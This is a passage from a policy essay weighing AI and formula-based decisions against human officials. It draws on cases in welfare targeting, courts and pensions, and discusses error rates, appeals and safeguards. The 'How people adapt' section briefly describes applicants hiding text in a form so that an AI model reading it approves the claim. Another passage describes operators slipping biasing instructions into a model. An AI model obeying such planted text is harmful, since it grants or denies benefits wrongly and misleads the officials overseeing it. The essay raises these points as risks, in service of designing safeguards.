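| Telangana | State officials and a software company | Neither the code nor the matching threshold | Existing government databases | State officials, after a household visit |
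| Haryana | State officials | Each family could see its own entries | Families and linked databases | State officials, once the pensioner had proved he was alive |
| Jordan | National Aid Fund, with World Bank support | Some indicators, but not the weights | Online forms, government databases and home visits | The Fund |

In all four systems, the organization that ran the system also decided whether it had made a mistake. Kenya's law provides for a separate dispute tribunal, and courts intervened in both Indian states, but few poor families can take a case that far.

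### Would villagers have chosen better?

The Kenyan audit did not compare the formula with other ways of finding poor people, and Lighthouse Reports makes no claim about which works best. Kenya had tried one alternative in 2020–21, when the government offered poor households free health insurance and let counties choose the recipients. Many counties relied on health volunteers and village elders, who drew up lists on paper. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* reports that chiefs, ward representatives and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. The program enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 percent completed the biometric registration, and many never learned that they had insurance.

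The study behind that brief, Maritim and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews with 23 officials and others involved. The interviewees also worried that the new formula would miss poor people and that applicants would manipulate it. The study did not measure how many households either method got wrong. The elders' lists had serious problems, but there is no figure to compare with the formula's 39 percent.

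In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 640 Indonesian villages to choose recipients of a cash payment by a formula (a proxy means test), by a meeting at which villagers ranked one another, or by a mixture of the two. The formula misclassified about 30 percent of households and the meetings about 33 percent. The mixture did no better than the meetings. Villagers were much happier with the lists they had made themselves.

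The researchers counted a household as poor if its consumption was low, which is what the formula was built to predict. The villagers seem to have defined poverty differently. Their rankings matched people's descriptions of their own situation more closely than the formula's did, so some of their apparent errors may have been good judgment about, for example, a widow with no one to help her.

The researchers in Indonesia found no sign that local elites had captured the meetings, but the payment was a one-time sum of about three dollars. In Kenya, the benefit was a year of free health insurance, which is worth more, and politicians did interfere with the lists. In a later study of larger Indonesian programs, the same researchers found that village leaders and their relatives were somewhat more likely to receive benefits, but that this cost poor people very little overall. The Indonesian result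 may depend on meetings where everyone can hear who gets chosen. In Kenya, a few volunteers and elders drew up the lists, and other villagers had less chance to object.

Formulas perform worse in some countries than in Indonesia. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for Australia's aid agency in which proxy means tests classed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households as not poor, depending on the country. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle 2018) compared several versions of these tests using data from nine African countries. It found that giving money to everyone, or by simple traits such as age and family size, reduced poverty about as much as the tests did for the same budget. Such rules leave less room for anyone to choose between families, because villagers can check a neighbor's age but not the weights in a regression. However, they also send money to people who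 do not need it, and officials must be able to verify the traits they use, which was difficult in Uganda because many old people could not prove their age.

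## The argument for AI decisions where officials are weak

Kenya's formula overcharges many poor families, but the elders and politicians who drew up the earlier lists also made bad choices. Supporters of AI decisions argue from comparisons like this. They ask whether a system would treat people better than the officials they deal with now, even if it makes mistakes of its own. For this to justify handing over a decision, five things have to be true:

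1. Officials decide these cases badly.
2. The AI system would decide the same cases better.
3. It would bind the people who now bend decisions.
4. Someone would find its errors and correct them.
5. The gains would last once people adapted to the system.

Many governments can show that their officials decide badly. There is much less evidence for the other four, and even a system that decides more accurately than officials do can leave more people without benefits.

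### The cost of leaving things as they are

The case for deploying AI is strongest where people are already losing a great deal, because waiting for a flawless system prolongs those losses. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In Jharkhand, many households were going without rations before the fingerprint machines arrived.

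In Andhra Pradesh, households in the early Smartcard group earned 35 rupees a week more from the employment scheme than those in the late group, which waited over two years. If that gain held all year round, the delay cost each late household roughly 3,600 rupees. The researchers needed a late group to find out whether the cards worked, but most governments that delay a reform learn nothing from the delay. People who lose money to a delay also get less attention than people a machine turns away, because no new policy caused their loss.

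An AI system also needs fewer competent people than an honest civil service does. A government that cannot find 50,000 reliable clerks may still find 20 reliable engineers and auditors. Those 20 would attract much larger bribes, though, so somebody has to watch them closely.

### What current AI adds

Earlier systems mostly needed structured data, such as a fingerprint, an income figure or a ticked box. Current AI models can read a scanned payslip or a long court file, and they can question an applicant in her own language. They can use some of the soft information that formulas leave out, provided somebody says it or writes it down. A letter explaining that a widow's sons have stopped sending money makes no difference to a proxy means test, but it could change an AI model's assessment. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to come most easily where the law has an if/then form, but that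 limit matters much less now.

A model's answers depend on its training and on instructions that system operators write in ordinary language. Changing either affects every decision at once. A minister who wants a thousand clerks to grant fewer pensions has to tell them all, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. With an AI system, one operator could add a sentence telling the model to be strict about missing documents. An applicant could not detect the change from her own refusal.

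The rule may also be unreadable. An auditor who has the weights of Kenya's formula can calculate any family's premium, but she cannot work out what an AI model will decide from its instructions, because the rest of the rule lies in billions of numbers inside the model. She can test the model by running the same thousand files through it before and after every change, which is easier than testing a thousand clerks. To do this, she needs access to the exact version the agency uses.

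### An AI assistant for judges in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash tested JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with Pakistan's judiciary. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 129,235 rulings and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and sends everything to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. A lottery divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges got the assistant and six evening lectures on how to use it. In the second, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 got only the general course.

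Judges who had the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who had the general course. District courts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals per case fell slightly, and judges did not report working longer hours. Mehmood and colleagues compared the assistant's cost with the salaries of the extra judges who would otherwise have been needed. They estimate that each dollar spent on the assistant saved the courts about 38 dollars, and at least 10 on cautious assumptions.

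The gain in resolved cases is less certain than the size of the lottery suggests. Court records count cases by district, so the researchers had to compare districts instead of judges. About three-quarters of the judges who enrolled got the full treatment, so a district's exposure may partly reflect how many of its judges signed up, which was not random. Districts with more and less exposure did look similar beforehand. The fall in appeals is reassuring but ambiguous, because a litigant who cannot afford to appeal looks the same in the records as one who accepts the ruling.

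The trial is good evidence that AI can help overworked officials, and newer models would probably help more. It provides little evidence about whether AI would decide the cases better, because judges still made the decisions. They also did not have to follow the assistant, so a judge who takes a bribe can still rule for the person who paid, and the assistant might help him write a more convincing judgment.

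JudgeGPT also created a new way to influence courts, through instructions that steer the model and that judges could neither see nor edit. The researchers have published these instructions, which are harmless and mainly tell the model to help with legal work and cite only cases it has been given. But a later operator could add a line that favored landlords over tenants, and hundreds of judges would get slightly different advice without knowing why.

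Pakistan's Supreme Court has since endorsed this limited role for AI, in an April 2025 ruling that Courting the Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan* describes as cautiously optimistic. Daily Times reported that the court allowed AI "only as a facilitative tool" and asked two judicial bodies to write guidelines. Limiting AI in this way protects litigants from a rule they cannot read, but it leaves a corrupt judge's discretion intact.

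### Automatic refusals in Brazil

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS), which pays pensions, maternity pay and other benefits, lets software refuse claims without a person looking at them. An internal INSS audit, *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), reports that software decided 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit in the first half of 2025 and refused 280,231 of them. Machine learning sorts pending claims into groups that look suitable for automatic decisions, and a fixed script then handles every new claim that fits one of these groups. Brazil is a middle-income country with several capable auditing bodies, so a poorer government would probably find such a system harder to control.

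Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found that 13.2 percent of staff refusals in 2023 were wrong, compared with 10.94 percent of automatic refusals in early 2024, according to Anota Manaus. These figures don't show that the software is more accurate, because staff get the harder claims. Suppose staff used to be wrong in 8 percent of their refusals of simple claims and 13 percent of their refusals of difficult ones. If software took over the simple claims and was wrong in 11 percent of its refusals, it would have a lower error rate than the staff who handle the difficult claims, but refusals of simple claims would be wrong more often than before.

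Some of the mistakes also came from how the institute managed its staff. Staff earned more if they met targets for the number of claims processed, and many told the auditors that managers valued speed far above quality. Staff often asked colleagues technical questions in a WhatsApp group because official answers took too long. The institute might have reduced these errors by changing the targets, without automating anything.

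The internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110 were based on answers that conflicted with the applicant's own documents or with official records. They blamed the form's confusing questions. A current AI model might do much better, because it could read the attached document, notice the conflict and ask the applicant about it.

It is less clear whether the software constrains the officials who set its rules. The benefits directorate sets them together with the technology directorate, and the auditors found that the institute had not formally documented the scenarios. In 2023 the federal comptroller's office, CGU, had already linked a rise in the share of claims refused to automatic analysis and warned that new refusal rules carried a high risk of wrong decisions. So a small group of officials could change the outcome of claims across the country through rules that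 nobody had properly written down. Such control can be worth money to the people who hold it, as it was with Madagascar's customs software, though the Brazilian audits describe carelessness, not bribery.

Auditors kept finding errors, but the error rate did not fall. *TCU aponta 16% de negativas de benefícios indevidas no INSS* (Prado, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the TCU put wrongful refusals at 16 percent and said the problem had got worse. The institute's own checks gave a similar result, with a conformity rate of 84 percent for 2025 (INSS, 2026), though it had earlier claimed to get about 92 percent of decisions right. Hurried staff may be as much to blame as the software.

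The institute did become much faster. O Popular's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026) reports that the queue for a decision fell from 3.13 million people in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July, during a push to clear it before elections. Refusals rose from about 401,500 a month in 2021 to 668,600 in early 2026. Borges's *TCU mantém benefícios do INSS em lista de alto risco* (2026) reports that the TCU cited the increase in refusals when it kept the institute's benefits on its high-risk list. But grants rose by slightly more, so about half of all claims ended in refusal in both periods. Mistakes are the larger worry, because if 16 percent of all refusals are wrong, about 107,000 people a month are denied a benefit they should have.

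Some mistakes occur in claims that are approved. JML Grupo's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that when the software grants a benefit, it ignores any part of a person's record that has an unresolved problem. A worker with two disputed years of contributions may get a smaller pension without learning that she could have corrected the record, and she is unlikely to appeal because her claim was approved. In June the TCU gave the institute 180 days to start notifying people.

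### When the more accurate system excludes more people

Appeals can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for a pension, and all of them are entitled to it. Officials wrongly refuse 20 percent, or 20,000, but reverse half of these refusals when people complain, so 10,000 go without. An AI system wrongly refuses only 12 percent, or 12,000, but the government reverses just 5 percent of these refusals, or 600. That leaves 11,400 people without a pension, 1,400 more than under the officials, even though the AI system's initial decisions were more accurate.

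If *w* is the share of entitled applicants wrongly refused, *a* the share of those who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, the share finally excluded is

w(1 − a × s)

If a tenth of the people who were refused appealed and half of them won, a twentieth of refusals would be reversed. That share would rise if more people appealed and half of them still won.

| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal against the AI system | Refusals reversed | People finally excluded |
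|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 11,400 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 10,800 |
| One-third | 2,000 | 10,000, the same as with officials |
| 50% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 80% | 4,800 | 7,200 |

The AI system excludes fewer people than the officials only if more than a third of the people it wrongly refuses file an appeal. If only one appeal in five succeeded, more than 83 percent would have to appeal. Many people will not, because they don't know who can change the decision or because a clerk tells them the computer decided. The ration cases in India and the automated rejection of Florence Atieno's appeal in Kenya show how this can happen.

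Counting only the people finally excluded is a little unfair to the AI system, because complaining to officials takes time and sometimes a bribe. If each successful complaint takes three months, people wrongly refused by officials lose a total of 150,000 months of pension in the first year, compared with 138,600 under the AI system. After two years, the totals are 270,000 under officials and 275,400 under the AI system. The AI system does less harm for about the first 20 months and more after that, so it may be the better choice for emergency cash, such as Togo's payments in 2020, but the worse one for a lifelong pension.

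Applying again also helps less when an AI system decides. If a second official made mistakes independently of the first, only 4,000 of the 100,000 people would be refused twice. But an AI system will usually give the same answer to the same file, so most of the 12,000 would be refused again unless they changed something in their files.

In Brazil, many people win benefits that a partly automated agency first refused them. Anota Manaus reports that 27 percent of the refused claims in the TCU's sample later succeeded on review, 13 percent in court and 37 percent only after a new application. The article does not make clear whether the sample contained only wrongful refusals. Courts ordered about 16 percent of the pensions and related benefits that the agency granted in 2023. Few low-capacity states have courts that could order benefits on this scale, so the same software would probably exclude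 more people in most of them.

### How people adapt

People change what they tell a system once they know what it rewards. In India, people manipulated village population figures, attendance photographs and phone locations, and they didn't need to understand software to do it.

In Brazil, rural workers can declare their own years of work, and the software checks the claim against official records. The audit found that it sometimes accepted a record for a different kind of work from the one declared. The audit does not show that anyone exploited this, but an agent who files hundreds of claims would probably notice what works. The software also refused people because they had misunderstood a question. A system like this can become easier for coached applicants to cheat while still excluding honest ones.

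People can use AI to forge a convincing payslip, or hide text in an application that the AI model reading it may treat as an instruction to approve. A firm bidding for contracts could test many versions of a bid on a similar model and submit the one that scores best. Honest applicants can also use AI to understand the form, which would help most where confusing questions cause most refusals. Gains measured in the first year may not last, so a government would need to keep comparing the system's decisions with what inspectors find when they visit people.

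### Does the same weakness spoil the AI system?

Critics can reply that whatever makes officials decide badly will usually damage the AI system too. A state that cannot supervise its clerks often has unreliable records for the system to use. It may lack people who can write a good software contract or check that the supplier keeps to it. It may have too few auditors, or auditors who are afraid to report what they find, and appeals may go to the same officials whose decisions the system was meant to replace.

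If this is right, many comparisons favor AI unfairly, because they set officials working under ordinary conditions against a system that researchers designed and monitored. Academics built JudgeGPT and monitored its use, and academics also helped build the property formula in Dakar. A fair test would give the AI system the ministry's own data, contractor, budget and appeals office. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) similarly argue for treating automated decision systems as interventions in how an institution works, instead of judging them only by how well they predict.

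The reply is strong, but it assumes that a weak state is weak everywhere. In Senegal's tax administration, officials knew little about expensive houses, while inspectors were good at choosing firms to audit. In Andhra Pradesh, senior officials wanted wages to reach workers, but village staff often did not. Moving decisions to the center can help the poor where senior officials are more honest than village staff. It would give ministers more power, however, even where they are the main source of corruption, as prosecutors allege they are in Albania.

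Jharkhand complicates the argument further, because its weak administration still introduced the machines quickly. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, conclude that priorities mattered more than a lack of capacity, because Andhra Pradesh tried to improve recipients' experience while Jharkhand tried to save money. But installing machines is easier than restoring a wrongly cancelled ration card, and a state that is good at the first but bad at the second may do the most harm.

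### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Muralidharan and colleagues recommend building in offline alternatives, putting recipients' experience ahead of savings, and measuring that experience continuously. They also want national surveys to include questions about Aadhaar, and more trust between the government and its critics. These recommendations concern fingerprint checks, but most also apply to AI decisions.

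The evidence is best for a manual override. It includes the results in Andhra Pradesh and Muralidharan and colleagues' account of Krishna, a district there where village revenue officers could approve a ration when the technology failed. About 2 percent of recipients in Krishna reported losing rations because of a failure, and officials usually resolved the problem quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, so this may be harder elsewhere. For people who always use the same shop, the researchers suggest an online fingerprint check only once a year, with offline checks in between. The equivalent for an AI system would be an official who can grant a benefit the system has refused, with a record of who did it and why.

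A staged start costs little and probably helps, though nobody has tested it separately from overrides. Andhra Pradesh introduced Smartcards over three to five years and corrected its procedures along the way. Kotwal and Ramaswami had expected Aadhaar to begin in cities with good connections and to reach places like Jharkhand only after engineers had fixed the faults. A staged start also lets a government compare offices with and without the system. Officials could first run an AI system on old cases without acting on its answers.

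Having people review a random sample of decisions is the best way to find errors that nobody appeals. If about 12 percent of refusals are wrong, checking a random sample of 450 will measure the rate to within about 3 percentage points, however many decisions the system makes. Reviewers should visit or call the applicants, because a wrong record looks consistent on a screen. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend making thousands of short calls a day. They tried phone-based monitoring in Telangana and found that it significantly improved service. However, calls miss people who have no phone and, as Brazil shows, measuring errors does not ensure that anyone corrects them.

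A government could also let the AI system grant claims but leave refusals to people. In the earlier example, suppose another 50,000 applicants are not entitled, and the system correctly marks all of them for refusal. Staff would then check 62,000 files instead of 150,000. If they still wrongly refused a fifth of the 12,000 entitled people in those files, 2,400 would go without, before any appeals. However, staff may simply agree with the system's recommended refusals, and they would regain the power to demand bribes from everyone in those files.

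Funded appeals matter a great deal in theory, but there is little evidence on how to make them work. They are also expensive. For the AI system in the example to match the officials, 4,000 of the people it wrongly refused would have to appeal. If a third of the 50,000 people who are not entitled also appealed, the government would have to hear about 20,700 cases to correct 2,000 mistakes. Even people who win may have to wait for their benefits. In August 2026, Brazil's pensions ministry wanted successful appeals to take effect automatically so that people would be paid sooner (Tomazelli 2026, *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS*).

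The evidence for giving outsiders control of a system's settings is mixed. Customs staff at Madagascar's main port found a way around the outside company that assigned inspectors, but the company's separate records exposed them. An outside body could similarly keep its own copy of an AI system's instructions and of a sample of its decisions. This would probably be more useful than requiring operators to report every change.

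**Published rules** help outsiders find mistakes, as reporters did in Kenya once they had the list of variables. Secrecy also lets insiders sell information, such as the cost estimate in a Bangladeshi tender. But families can use a published formula to work out which possessions to hide, and publishing an AI model's instructions reveals only part of the rule. Publishing the system's decisions on a fixed set of invented cases, and repeating this after every change, would be more useful. Operators might tune the system to those cases, so auditors would also need some secret cases.

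### Should the burden of proof fall on the system?

Muralidharan and colleagues believe that biometric checks can be worth having if governments design them well. They point out that India collects little tax and so cannot afford to ignore theft. But they want officials to delete a ration card only after a home visit and a year without use. Jharkhand's mass cancellation of 2017 would not have met these conditions.

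Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera doubt that such safeguards will survive in practice. In an interview published by LSE, Drèze argued that one new payment system should be "an option, not a compulsion", because it needed several unreliable technologies to work at once. If fingerprints, phones, the internet and a server each worked 95 percent of the time, independently, only 81 percent of payment attempts would succeed. Khera (2019) argues that Aadhaar's promoters misunderstood what was wrong with welfare, since they blamed fake beneficiaries for much of the loss. In Ideas for India, Khera, Drèze and Anmol Somanchi add that the brief reduction in theft under reconciliation does not change their verdict of "pain without gain".

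Both sides want alternatives for people whose fingerprint scans fail, and neither thinks the machines alone helped in Jharkhand. They differ mainly over how much to expect of governments. Muralidharan and colleagues treat the emphasis on savings as a legitimate political choice that another government could make differently. But this also supports the critics' fear, because nothing in the technology stops a government from using it to save money. A voluntary system would protect people better than a promise to put them first, but it would let some fraud continue.

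In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict individual outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and base decisions on those predictions. They argue that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless developers can show how they avoid a set of common flaws. For example, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, the data may come from people or conditions unlike those the system is used on, and people may change their behavior to get a better score. They also argue that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save, as the 20,700 appeals in the example would. *AI cannot predict the future*, a newsletter post about the paper, offers 27 questions that activists and developers can use to test a system.

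Their argument does not cover every AI decision. It applies more directly to choosing whom to audit by predicting what an audit would recover. Checking whether someone has paid enough contributions for a pension, or estimating the rent of a house, does not predict a person's future. Several of the flaws still matter for these other systems, especially poor data, gaming and weak appeals.

Supporters of deployment can fairly object that nobody asks existing officials to prove they are legitimate. If a clerk takes bribes to approve pensions, a rule that blocks any new system until it meets a high standard protects the clerk. But the clerk's power is limited to his district, and people already know roughly how he behaves. A faulty AI system could refuse people across the country before anyone noticed. This is a good reason to require more evidence before letting a system refuse benefits nationwide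 than before trying it in a few districts where people can still go to an official.
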